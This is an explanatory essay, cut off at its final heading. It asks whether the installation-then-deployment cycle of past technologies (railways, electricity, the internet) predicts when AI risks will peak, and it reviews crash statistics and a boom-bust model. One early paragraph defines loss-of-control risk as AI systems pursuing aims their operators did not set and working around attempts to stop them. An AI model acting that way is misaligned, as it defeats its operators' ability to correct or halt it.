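# Does the installation-then-deployment pattern of past technologies predict when AI risks will peak?

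## What is the installation-then-deployment pattern, and what would it mean for risk to peak?

The installation-then-deployment pattern is a theory of how major technologies spread through an economy. Investors first pour money into a new technology and the infrastructure it needs, usually more than the technology can yet earn back. A crash follows, and then the technology comes into broad, everyday use over decades. The economist Carlota Perez gave the theory its best-known form in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*.

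The theory matters for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems to give a timetable for them. If AI is still in the speculative first half, most of its use lies ahead, and perhaps most of its harm does too. Judging that inference requires knowing what Perez claims and deciding what it means for a risk to peak, which can be read in at least three ways.

### The four phases

Perez writes in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who thought innovation financed by borrowing drove capitalism. Schumpeter, like the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev before him, looked for waves of roughly fifty years in economic output. Perez began with the same approach but later stopped using output as her measure. She writes in *From long waves to great surges* (Perez, 2015) that the 1920s helped change her mind. The older dating put that decade in a downswing, yet the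 United States was booming, and most of the technologies behind the post-war boom were already beginning to spread. She now tracks how far a cluster of related technologies has spread through the economy. On a graph, this spread forms an S-shaped curve that a crash interrupts in the middle. Perez calls the whole movement along one such curve a great surge of development, or surge.

A technological revolution sets off each surge. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, uses the term more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" rather than a single invention. The constellation generally includes a cheap input that almost every industry can use (such as coal, oil or microchips), new products and a new infrastructure.

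Perez (2004), in *Finance and technical change*, divides a surge into two periods of about twenty to thirty years each, installation and deployment. Installation opens with irruption, in which the new technology appears and a few firms make startling profits from it, and closes with frenzy, in which speculation takes over. Next comes the turning point, which brings a crash, a recession and reforms. Deployment then opens with synergy, years of steady and fairly widespread growth, and closes with maturity, when markets fill up and new ideas run short. In the book, the phases run from eight years to fifteen or more, and Perez admits that choosing the year when one gives way to the next is a matter of judgement.

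### Why a crash comes in the middle

The process starts before the new technology arrives. In the maturity phase of the previous surge, established firms still earn large profits but find fewer good places to reinvest them, so money accumulates. Some of it goes into foreign loans. British lenders paid for canals in American states in the 1820s and 1830s, and lenders in rich countries similarly financed developing countries in the 1960s and 1970s. Perez notes that each wave of lending led to a debt crisis. Some of the money also goes into speculative schemes, and some reaches entrepreneurs whom nobody would have funded a few years earlier.

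In her account, finance moves first because it has less to lose. Production capital, meaning the firms that make things, has its wealth in plant, trained staff, suppliers and know-how suited to the existing technology, so these firms tend to stick with it. Financial capital, meaning the people and institutions that shift money in search of the best return, can drop a technology as soon as it disappoints. But financiers can also misjudge new technologies. J.P. Morgan took a risk on Edison's electrical work in 1878, but years later he saw cars as a toy for the rich and turned Henry Ford away. The first backers of a technological revolution therefore tend to be family, friends and a few venture capitalists who understand the technology.

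Then a highly visible breakthrough, such as Intel's microprocessor in 1971, starts a rush, and high profits attract many imitators. The new firms grow very fast but are still too small to lift the whole economy, while the old industries that make up most of it stagnate and lay people off.

Success soon attracts more money than the new industries can absorb. By the frenzy phase, wealth is concentrated in few hands, and much of it goes into the build-out of the technology's physical infrastructure. Investors overbuild, as they did with British canals in the 1790s and railways in the 1840s, and the revenue they expect cannot arrive on time. Meanwhile, buyers bid up shares because other buyers are doing so, and share prices no longer reflect what firms earn. Perez interprets the bubble as a huge episode of credit creation that pays for infrastructure that cautious bankers, whose habits formed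 in the previous surge, would have been slow to fund. That infrastructure remains after the bubble bursts.

The bubble bursts because share prices have outrun earnings and the new industries can already make more than existing customers will buy. The crash causes hardship and anger, which create pressure to change the rules. Governments regulate finance and enlarge the market through public spending or by redistributing income. Perez's examples are the repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports into Britain, and the Bretton Woods conference, which set up the monetary order after the Second World War. A turning point can take a few months or many years, and nothing guarantees a good outcome. Perez notes that after the American panic of 1893, big industrialists and financiers all but ran the economy, and the practices of the boom continued until at least 1907.

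If reform works, the firms that produce goods take the lead from financiers. By then the infrastructure reaches most places, workers know the technology and customers are comfortable with it, so each further product is easier to sell. For example, once households had mains power and were used to refrigerators, radios and vacuum cleaners, manufacturers could easily sell them washing machines, freezers and colour televisions. In the book's wording, which the technology newsletter Stratechery reprints, the new way of doing things "becomes normal best practice". Eventually opportunities become scarce, profits again build up without good places to invest them, and the next surge begins to form.

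### The five surges

Perez counts five surges since the Industrial Revolution. The turning points below use her 2015 dates, which build on her 2002 book and later work.

| Surge | Start, and the event that signals it | Core country | Speculation before the crash | Turning point | Boom of the deployment period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill | Britain | Canal mania | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
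| Steam and railways | 1829, the *Rocket* locomotive | Britain | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant | Britain, United States, Germany | Infrastructure abroad, with London's money | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T | United States | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war golden age |
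| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | United States | Internet mania of the 1990s, then finance and housing in the 2000s | 2000–03, then 2008 with no end date | Still a question mark in 2015 |

The pattern is less regular than the two-part scheme suggests. The surges began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The third took 15 years to reach its turning point, and the fifth took 29. Perez calls the dating "inevitably fuzzy" and says the regularity lies more in the type of process than in dates or durations. The third surge had several crashes, most of them outside the leading economies, and the fifth had already had two when she drew up the list. She deliberately leaves wars, floods and gold discoveries out of the model, which she presents as an aid to reading history. This leaves a lot of room to fit the model to the historical record, and Roehner (2003), reviewing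 *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, warned that free parameters could outnumber the observations.

### Adoption and access

Economists use a related term, general-purpose technology, for a single technology that many industries can use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that prompts further inventions where it is adopted. Electricity is the standard example. Each of Perez's revolutions is a bundle of such technologies, and Perez places electricity in the surge of steel and heavy engineering because generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. Both ideas imply a delay, because a technology of this kind brings its full benefits only after its users have made substantial changes, such as to how they lay out workplaces, whom they train and which rules they follow.

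That delay concerns adoption, meaning the share of people or firms that use a technology and how much they use it. Perez's curve roughly tracks adoption. It doesn't show access, the number of people who could use a given capability if they chose to. If a telephone company switches on direct international dialling, every subscriber has access the same day, but the number who call other countries, and how often they call, may rise for twenty years as prices fall and relatives move abroad.

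Some harms grow with adoption, while others require only access. Wrong-number calls to foreign cities become more common as more people use international telephone service, but a swindler who wants to cheat pensioners overseas can start as soon as the service opens. With AI, access to a capability can also spread from the first developer to many others, as rivals build systems that can do the same thing or the original developer opens its system to the public. This spread is called capability diffusion, and it can happen much faster than firms reorganise.

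### Three kinds of risk and three kinds of peak

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a technology to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm from failure or careless use, as when a hospital relies on software that recommends the wrong dose. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their operators did not set, and that the operators cannot stop them. The hospital can switch its software off once somebody notices the problem, but in a loss of control the operators try to intervene and fail, because the system works around them or has already spread beyond their reach. Railways and power stations offer no precedent for this, because even a runaway train that nobody can stop has no aims.

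Any of these risks can peak on three measures. The first is total harm, the damage a technology does in a year, which peaks in the worst year. The second is harm per use, the average damage from one unit of use, such as deaths per passenger-mile. Total harm is harm per use multiplied by the amount of use in a year. The third is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, a single event far larger than the ordinary toll.

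These can fall in different decades. Imagine a country that takes up a new heating gas, with the following (invented) figures.

| Years after launch | Homes using the gas | Deaths per million homes | Deaths in homes that year | Chance that year of a depot explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 200 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 | 2 million | 40 | 80 | 1 in 100 |
| 35 | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
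| 50 | 25 million | 4 | 100 | 1 in 5,000 |

In year 5, amateurs are installing the heaters, and the risk to each home is at its highest. By year 35, the heaters are twenty times safer, but there are so many of them that more people die than in any other year shown. The risk from the depots follows a different pattern. In year 15, rival suppliers have hurriedly built enormous tanks beside the cities, and the country has no inspectors yet.

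If an explosion would kill 50,000 people, a 1-in-100 chance of one amounts to 500 deaths on average. That makes year 15 easily the most dangerous of the four, although its recorded toll is less than half that of year 35. A historian who had only the death statistics would probably miss this danger, because even if the chance stayed at 1 in 100 a year for ten years, there would be about a 90% chance that no depot exploded. Records of past harm are therefore a poor guide to the third peak, though they are a decent guide to the first two.

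### The inference under test

Applied to AI, the pattern suggests an argument with four steps.

1. AI is going through a surge, or through something with the same shape.
2. It is still in the installation period: investors are paying for a build-out of data centres, and the crash has not come.
3. Broad use of a technology comes in the deployment period, after the crash.
4. A technology does the most harm when its use is broadest.

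If all four hold, the worst of AI's harm would come after a crash, perhaps decades from now. By Perez's figures, recessions after past crashes lasted between two and thirteen years, and a deployment period takes another twenty to thirty. If the crash came tomorrow, AI use would reach its widest extent roughly 22 to 43 years from now.

Perez does not make this argument. She counts AI as a development within the fifth surge, comparable to plastics within the fourth, which conflicts with step 1. She holds a milder version of step 3, in which adoption is well under way before the crash. By the frenzy phase, the new infrastructure already covers enough ground to be useful and more and more firms are adopting the technology. The crash then slows its spread. As markets in the leading countries become saturated, investment also moves to poorer countries, so the broadest use arrives at different times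 in different places.

Step 4 does not come from her. The harms she writes about are lost jobs, widening inequality and the political anger that follows. She places the worst of these in the installation period and around the turning point, with relief in deployment if the reforms succeed. Accidents and fraud need not follow the same timing, since they depend on how many people use a technology, or could use it, and with what safeguards. Step 4 is also plausible only for total harm. In the gas example, it is roughly right about deaths in the home but wrong about the depots, which were most dangerous when 2 million homes had the gas and another 23 million had yet to connect.

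## How did the cycle run in railways, electricity and the internet?

Railways, electricity and the internet are the usual evidence for the pattern, and all three had a famous crash. The pattern can give a timetable for AI only if most users also adopted each technology after its crash, with roughly the same delay each time. Checking this requires five facts about each case: how much of gross domestic product (GDP) investors spent on the build-out in a year, how far share prices rose and fell, what infrastructure survived, when the technology reached half of its eventual users, and how many years separated that point from the crash.

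The halfway year is the least certain of the five. Nobody counted how many Britons had travelled by train in 1850, so the railway estimate has to use the length of the network instead of the number of users.

### Railways in Britain

The Railway Mania of the 1840s fits Perez's account best. A British railway company needed Parliament's permission to build, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell, so the yearly approvals are a good record of the excitement. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives the length of line approved as 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and eight in 1850.

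Railway construction lagged behind speculation. Investors paid a small deposit on each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company called in as work went on. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but spending peaked two years later at about £44 million, which was 7.3% of GDP and more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. By the end of 1849 the best-known index of railway shares had fallen by 64% (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). Shares in one northern line, some of them owned by Charlotte Brontë, rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20.

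The new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had promised that they would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in about £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs tended to be 50 to 100% higher, and yearly revenue was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. Many people at the time blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks the fraud only hid the trouble for a while, and that investors could have worked out from their newspapers that there would not be enough traffic. Some economic historians judge the investors less harshly, because established railways were raising their dividends until 1847 and high share prices were therefore not obviously foolish.

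The railways kept expanding despite investors' losses. The network grew from 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850, and most of the new track opened after share prices had turned down. Railway revenue rose in every year of the slump, from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850, and reached £26.4 million in 1860. Traffic on new lines kept growing for decades, though too slowly to make up the losses of anyone who had bought shares in 1845. Most people had expected it to level off after a couple of years, as Odlyzko (2022) explains in *The railway mania of the 1860s*.

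The network passed 10,000 miles in 1859, about half of its peak of roughly 20,000 miles around 1914. That was 14 years after share prices peaked, which broadly fits Perez's scheme. Passenger journeys, a better measure of how much people used the railways, did not reach half their pre-war level until the 1880s.

Britain had two other railway manias, and neither fits the pattern as well. The first came in the mid-1830s. At its height, investors committed to spending more than 8% of a year's GDP, and cost overruns later doubled the cost. Share prices fell sharply after 1836, but Odlyzko (2010) shows in *This time is different* that investment continued for about six more years, through depressions and a crisis in which the Bank of England had to borrow from the Bank of France. Railway investment was about 2% of GDP in both 1838 and 1839.

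Those investors did well in the end. Somebody who bought one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway, and took up all the further shares the company offered, had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and held shares worth £172. A year later the dividend came to nearly 10% of the money invested, when government bonds paid about 3%. Most lines did worse, but investors in the mania as a whole earned above-market returns. This helps to explain why people were so trusting in 1845, because they had already seen a railway bubble burst and patient investors profit afterwards.

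The third mania came in the 1860s, in the deployment period of Perez's railway surge, when, on her account, financiers give way to the firms that produce goods. Few people would buy ordinary railway shares after the 1840s, so promoters and building contractors found other ways to raise money. One was the Lloyd's bond, a railway's certified promise to pay for goods or services, which let the railway get round the legal limit on borrowing. The mania absorbed about £170 million, close to 20% of a year's GDP, most of it in about four years. It added roughly as much track as the mania of the 1840s. The finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866, and railway shares fell again in 1867.

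### Railways in the United States

Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, counts three booms and busts in American railways between 1869 and 1896. The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. At the peak, railways spent $400 million a year, which Ahamed puts at nearly 5% of GDP. Justin Fox, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), gets closer to 6% using a different pair of historical series. Both put the average over the 1870s and 1880s at about 2.5%.

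The first bust began with Jay Cooke, a banker who had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a railway from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast through mostly empty country. War between France and Prussia had unsettled European lenders, who had long financed much of America's track, and by early 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railway his depositors' money. On 18 September 1873 the big New York banks stopped lending to him and his bank closed. The stock exchange then suspended trading for ten days.

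The damage spread widely because American railways had financed more than three quarters of their construction with bonds. A British railway could cut its dividend when profits were poor, but an American one had to pay fixed interest or go bankrupt. Within two years a third of American railway bonds had defaulted. *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, a study of the market since 1866, puts defaults in 1873–75 at 36% of the face value of all American corporate bonds, much worse than any episode in the 1930s. Shares fell by 25% in the panic, according to Financial History (2023), and the railways did not expand much again until 1879.

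Railways then expanded faster than ever. New track peaked at 12,984 miles in 1887, the economic historian David Whitten writes in *The Depression of 1893*, and by 1892 only 44% of railway shares paid a dividend. The panic of 1893 followed, and by 1897 companies that owned about a third of the country's track had gone through bankruptcy, according to EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*. Railway investment fell to 0.3% of GDP, according to Fox.

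Whitten attributes the depression to more than a railway bust. Farm prices had been falling for twenty years, Europe was already in a slump, and British investors were selling American securities and taking gold home. Trouble in Europe therefore helped determine when the American crashes of both 1873 and 1893 happened. Perez's explanation, that a boom outgrows its own market, can account for the overbuilding in each case but not for the year it ended.

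Melville Ulmer's *Long Cycles* (1954) dates the troughs in American railway investment to the mid-1870s, the mid-1880s, the 1890s, around 1920 and the early 1930s. The cycles between them lasted 10 to 23 years. Anyone who concluded from the first trough that a crash comes only once, halfway through a technology's spread, would have been wrong three or four times.

The lasting gain from the railways was the track. The American network peaked at about 254,000 miles in 1916 and had passed half that length by about 1885, 12 years after the crash of 1873 and eight years before the crash of 1893. It is unclear from Perez's dates which crash counts as the turning point for American railways, because the first came late in the deployment period of her railway surge and the second belongs to the turning point of her surge of steel and heavy engineering.

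### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its first New York power station, on Pearl Street, in 1882. Local lighting companies had little cash, so manufacturers of electrical equipment often accepted their shares and bonds as part payment. In the panic of 1893, hardly anybody wanted these securities. General Electric, formed by a merger the year before, had to sell a large block of them at a fraction of their face value to pay its debts. This speculative boom and crash was small, and few people were using the technology yet. In 1899 only about 3% of American homes had electric light.

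In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) cited electric motors as a precedent to try to explain why firms had bought so many computers without any visible rise in productivity. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

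David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to each machine. The shaft kept turning, and wasting power, even when only one machine was working. Machines had to be within reach of the belts, so owners arranged them around the engine on several floors of a heavily built factory, regardless of the order of the work.

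Most owners who first bought motors kept the shafts and belts. They replaced the steam engine with one large motor, or with a few motors that each drove a group of machines, and this saved some fuel. The bigger gain came when every machine had its own motor. An owner could then build a light, single-storey factory, arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put cranes and better lighting where the shafts had been.

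That required a new building, and it made little sense to scrap a factory that still worked just to save on power, particularly before about 1914, when electricity from the public supply was still fairly expensive. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of plant. Change came fastest where firms were building from scratch.

David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the growth in electric motors. This is a statistical association, and assembly lines and a shortage of cheap immigrant labour also gave firms reasons to reorganise in that decade. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a bubble, still lists electricity as a case in which the gains may not come until firms reorganise. David warned against pushing the comparison with computers too far, because information does not behave like electric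 current.

The delay he describes also did not depend on a crash. Factories took decades to adapt to electricity because buildings wear out slowly and people learn slowly. The gains arrived during the boom of the 1920s, several years before the 1929 crash.

That boom was the second one in electricity. Promoters such as Samuel Insull in Chicago built layers of holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in other companies. Each layer borrowed money, so a small rise in profits at the power stations at the bottom became a large one for shareholders at the top, while a small fall could wipe them out. By 1932 eight groups controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned power industry. That April, Insull's main holding company went into receivership. By that summer, the Dow Jones average of utility shares had lost nearly 90% of its value.

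It is harder to say how much investors had spent on electricity. *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*, from the newsletter From Poverty to Progress, puts the electrical build-out on a scale comparable to the railways, but describes the worldwide data as fragmented. Ahamed lists the 1920s among the great investment surges, though cars and housing account for much of that surge.

The power stations and lines kept running, because the local companies that owned them mostly stayed profitable. Most American homes were already connected, with the share rising from about 35% in 1920 to 53% in 1925 and 68% in 1930. The Depression interrupted the spread, and the share was still 68% in 1935, but it had reached 94% by 1950. Farms were the main exception. Only about one in ten had a mains supply in 1930, and most of the rest got it after the federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935.

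The halfway year for homes was therefore 1925, which is 32 years after the crash of 1893 and four years before the crash of 1929. Perez's scheme points to the earlier crash, since it places electricity in the steel surge, with a turning point in the early 1890s, and household appliances in the next surge, that of cars and mass production. This is reasonable as history but much less useful for forecasting, because somebody watching utility shares collapse in 1930 would have had good reason to think that the turning point for electricity had just come.

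### The internet

The internet boom has the best-documented share prices. On 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public, the NASDAQ index of mostly technology companies closed at 1,005. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, it peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell 77% to 1,185 in September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain its peak until 2018. Young companies did worst. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion on the stock market in February 2000, after a year in which it sold $30 million worth of toys. It closed in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents.

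Very little of this left anything behind, since a failed website has few assets. The infrastructure came from a parallel boom in telecommunications. By Fox's figures, American businesses' investment in computers, other information equipment and software peaked at 4.6% of GDP at the end of 2000, and telecommunications alone came to about 1%. Telephone and network companies laid fibre-optic cable between cities based on forecasts that were far too high. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was actually doubling about once a year.

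The result resembled the British railways of 1848, although Odlyzko estimates that the Railway Mania was more than ten times larger relative to the economy. Demand grew quickly, but supply had grown far faster. In 2002 companies were using only about 2.7% of the fibre they had laid. That figure overstates the waste, because digging the trench is the main expense and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the ground is open. But prices for network capacity collapsed, and the companies had borrowed heavily. Global Crossing, which had laid cable under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $22 billion of assets on its books. Investors from Singapore later bought a majority of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002.

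The cheap fibre made later services easier to supply, and some of it is still in use. But the internet had already spread widely before the crash. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults were online in 2000, the year of the crash, which was roughly halfway to the eventual share of about 95%.

Newer ways of getting online did arrive later. Hardly any American homes had broadband in 2000. Around 2006, about 40% of adults had it, half of its eventual share. Smartphones, which became popular after the iPhone's release in 2007, reached their halfway point around 2012. Worldwide, half of the population was online by about 2018. These dates fit a pattern of a crash followed by broad use within ten or twenty years, but a historian can get that result for almost any technology by choosing a late enough version of it.

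Perez and Stratechery disagree about whether deployment followed the dot-com crash. For Stratechery, the crash was the turning point and the next two decades were the deployment period, with over four billion people online and established firms such as Apple and Google earning the best returns. Perez replied in 2019 that the world was still in something like the 1930s, with two frenzies behind it and no golden age yet. She judges deployment by whether growth reaches most of society, so she can accept that everyone has a smartphone and still say that deployment has not begun.

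Neither reading supports using the cycle to predict when AI risks will peak, because in both cases internet use spread widely before the deployment period began. If Stratechery is right, half of American adults were already using the internet by then. If Perez is right, several billion more people came online during the prolonged turning point.

### The dates side by side

The table measures each gap from the year in which share prices peaked or a panic broke out. British shares took four years to hit bottom, so counting from the low point would shorten the first gap from 14 years to ten. The gaps range from eight years before a crash to 32 years after one. The two positive gaps for railways, 12 and 14 years, are close together and give the pattern its best support here, though they are based on track mileage, not passenger numbers. A dash means there is no good comparable series.

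| Crash | Investment at its height, share of GDP | Share prices | What the build-out left | Halfway year | Gap between crash and halfway year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | 7.3% (1847) | Down 64% by end of 1849 | Network tripled to 6,621 miles, 1844–50 | 1859 (track) | 14 years after |
| American railways, 1873 | Nearly 5% (Ahamed) or nearly 6% (Fox) | Down 25% in the panic | Network doubled to 70,000 miles, 1865–72 | About 1885 (track) | 12 years after |
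| American railways, 1893 | — (average of about 2.5% in the 1870s and 1880s) | — | About 177,000 miles by 1893 | About 1885 (track) | 8 years before |
| American electricity, 1893 | — | — | City power stations | 1925 (homes); about 1920 (factory power) | 32 years after; about 27 years after |
| American electricity, 1929 | — | Utilities down nearly 90% by 1932 | Power stations and regional lines | 1925 (homes); about 1920 (factory power) | 4 years before; about 9 years before |
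| Internet in the United States, 2000 | 4.6% for all information technology; about 1% for telecommunications | Up fivefold from 1995, then down 77% by 2002 | Long-distance fibre, mostly unused in 2002 | 2000 (any access); about 2006 (home broadband); about 2012 (smartphones) | Same year; 6 years after; 12 years after |

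## How reliable is the pattern as a rule?

Historians return to railways, electricity and the internet partly because their crashes were spectacular, so a list of such cases cannot show how often a technology spreads without a crash. Finding that out requires choosing technologies on some other basis and then counting the crashes.

### Counting the crashes

Goldfarb and Kirsch set out to do this. They compare the usual method to studying the diets of horses that won the Triple Crown, which shows nothing unless someone also checks what the losers ate. They used a list of 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, taken from the literature on long waves, the tradition in which Perez also writes. Researchers in that tradition had picked the innovations for their economic importance, not for how their shares performed. No database of share prices reached back to the early telephone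 or steel industries, so Goldfarb and Kirsch built some price indices themselves and read digitised newspapers to learn what investors expected at the time.

They call a large rise in prices followed by a large fall a "boom and bust episode". They count it as a bubble only if many novices were buying, drawn in by a recognisable story about the technology. They settle on four conditions that make a bubble more likely.

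The first is uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the innovation. Early investors in cars, for example, could not know whether to back firms that sold cars to the public or firms that sold tyres to car makers. The second is the presence of "pure-play" firms, whose fortunes depend on the one technology, so investors can bet on it directly. They cannot do this when the technology grows up inside a large, diversified company. The third is a story or event that leads many people to the same belief, such as the dot-com slogan "get big fast" or Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic. The last is a supply of inexperienced investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, and recent entrants made 40% by 2000.

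Stories and novices are also part of the definition of a bubble, so every bubble has them. Uncertainty and pure-play firms are more informative, because an episode can qualify as a bubble without either. The list also leaves out innovations that never became important, and it stops before the microprocessor.

Other researchers have counted how often new technologies led to bubbles or busts. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, of which 37, or 73%, had led to bubbles. William Gildea went through nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that about 200 of these had a boom that needed a physical build-out, and that three in four of those booms ended in a bust. Share prices in the busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their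 peak.

The first figure of about 75% is a share of innovations, and the second is a share of booms. By Gildea's count, only about 150 of nearly 800 technologies, or just under a fifth, went through a build-out boom and then a bust. The share of booms is more useful for AI, since investors are paying for a build-out. It also gives a rough probability of a severe crash. If three quarters of build-out booms end in a bust, and half of those busts are deeper than 58%, about three in eight build-out booms lead to a fall that large.

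Warren and Gildea's article gives the counts but not how steep a rise makes a boom or how deep a fall makes a bust. The median suggests that at least half of the busts were much worse than an ordinary bad year. Hindsight may still inflate the proportion of booms that ended in busts, because people tend to call a steep rise a boom if a fall follows and growth if it continues. A list of past booms could therefore leave out some that ended well.

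A count based on share prices also misses build-outs that governments paid for. Most American farms got electricity with the help of federal loans, and fuel taxes largely paid for the interstate highways. Both build-outs were enormous, but neither had shares that could crash. Gildea has found a regularity in build-outs that private investors finance, especially under two conditions. He and Warren note that busts tended to come where investors could buy shares in firms devoted to the one technology, and where outside money, much of it debt, paid for the work. Goldfarb and Kirsch call firms of the first kind pure plays. The second condition fits the heavily indebted American railways of 1873.

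A bust need not ruin patient investors, either. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* summarises a 2026 yearbook from the bank UBS that covers markets from 1900 to 2025. American railways shrank from 63% of the country's stock market in 1900 to 1% today, yet railway shares have beaten the market since 1900. Technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the last 29 years, against 10.0% for the American market. A dollar invested in technology would have grown to about $46, compared with $16 in the market, despite the crash of 2000. But the yearbook's railway record begins after the panics of 1873 and 1893, so it leaves out the investors who paid for most of the track.

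### Deutsche Bank's warning signs

Analysts at Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies from the past two centuries, from railways to semiconductors, to see whether share prices give any warning before a bust. They defined five market signals. According to 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AI shares had reached three of the five.

| Signal | Reached for AI? |
|---|---|
| The technology's leading shares have doubled in two years | Yes |
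| They have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same two years | Yes |
| The price of shares relative to their average earnings over the business cycle is more than 1.5 times its 20-year average | Yes |
| An index weighted towards the largest of the leading firms has beaten an equally weighted one by 25% in two years | No |
| The number of leading firms has doubled in three years | No |

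In past cycles with three signals, prices fell by a median of 67% from peak to trough. That median comes from at most 19 cases, and probably far fewer. The first two signals also tend to occur together, so three signals are weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. A group of shares that doubles in two years has beaten the rest by at least 50 percentage points unless the rest rose by more than 50%, which rarely happens.

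The analysts do not use the signals to predict when a slump will come. *Achtung*, a German report on the study (Werther, 2026), quotes them as saying that history does not necessarily point to an imminent slump. Earlier shake-outs usually began with something outside the industry, such as a recession or a tightening of credit, and the analysts think neither is likely soon. The American railway panics also had an outside cause, since trouble in Europe helped to bring them on.

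The analysts come closest to a timetable with their figures for general-purpose technologies in computing. Share prices for these technologies, relative to the market, peaked about 5.4 years after launch, and the typical technology lost half of its relative gain between the fifth and tenth years. The analysts count AI's age from the release of ChatGPT four years ago, which would put the peak in the spring of 2028. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in June 2017. Counting 5.4 years from then puts the peak in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the boom in AI shares had hardly begun.

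The analysts warn that AI could be at an early stage as a technology but a late one as a stock-market trade. Earlier technologies often took many years to reward investors, while recent computing technologies made their largest gains in the first five years. This suggests that the financial cycle has sped up, but there is no reason to assume that the use of the technology has sped up by the same amount.

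### A model of booms and busts

Counts show how often booms end badly but not why. In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) use a mathematical model to look for a cause. An "AI winter" is a period when money and interest drain out of AI research, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s.

The first half of the model is a network of ten technologies, each linked to five related ones on average. Each technology grows quickly, then levels off as it nears a ceiling that represents the size of its market. The ceiling rises as related technologies develop, much as better batteries enlarge the market for electric cars. Roman and Bertolotti call this influence "diffusion", but they mean how technologies stimulate one another, not how many people use them.

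The second half describes the market for a single product, with three rules:

- change in supply = *b* × investment − *d* × supply
- change in demand = *r* × demand × (1 − demand ÷ ceiling) − *α* × supply × demand
- change in investment = *α* × supply × demand − *c* × investment

Demand here means customers still waiting to buy. It recovers at rate *r* as people need the product again, and shrinks as they buy it. Sales (the *α* term) attract investment, and investment adds to supply at rate *b*. Old capacity wears out at rate *d*, and investment declines at rate *c* without sales to attract it.

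The cycle comes from the delay between investment and new supply. Strong sales attract investment, but the new supply arrives after sellers have served many of the waiting customers. Sales then drop, investors leave and capacity wears out until demand recovers enough to start the process again.

The equations have a balance point, where demand equals (*c* × *d*) ÷ (*α* × *b*) and nothing changes. Whether a market settles there depends on its ceiling. If *c*, *d* and *r* are all 1, it settles when the ceiling is below a threshold a little over five times the balance level of demand. Above that, the swings never die out. Progress in related technologies raises the ceiling, so it can push a steady market into a permanent cycle. Investment becoming more productive can do the same, because it lowers the balance level.

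When Roman and Bertolotti join the two halves, they find that too much investment or too much diffusion can produce boom-and-bust cycles. These cycles are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different course later. If real markets behave this way, nobody could forecast the year of a crash far in advance, even with the right equations.

The model omits much of what matters to Perez, including lenders, share prices and governments, so it cannot produce a credit bubble, a panic or a reform. All the technologies in the network grow and respond at the same rates. Demand returns as hunger does after a meal, in the paper's own comparison, which suits goods that people replace often better than railway track that lasts for decades. The model is meant to explore how such systems behave and is not fitted to the history of any of Perez's surges.

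The model reproduces the boom and bust in non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that people traded online, using records of 6.1 million transactions between 2017 and 2021. No deployment period followed that market's crash. The model also contains nothing like a turning point, since the conditions that cause one bust remain in place to cause the next. It supports the idea that booms overshoot, but not that one crash divides a technology's life into two periods.

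### The case against a fixed cycle

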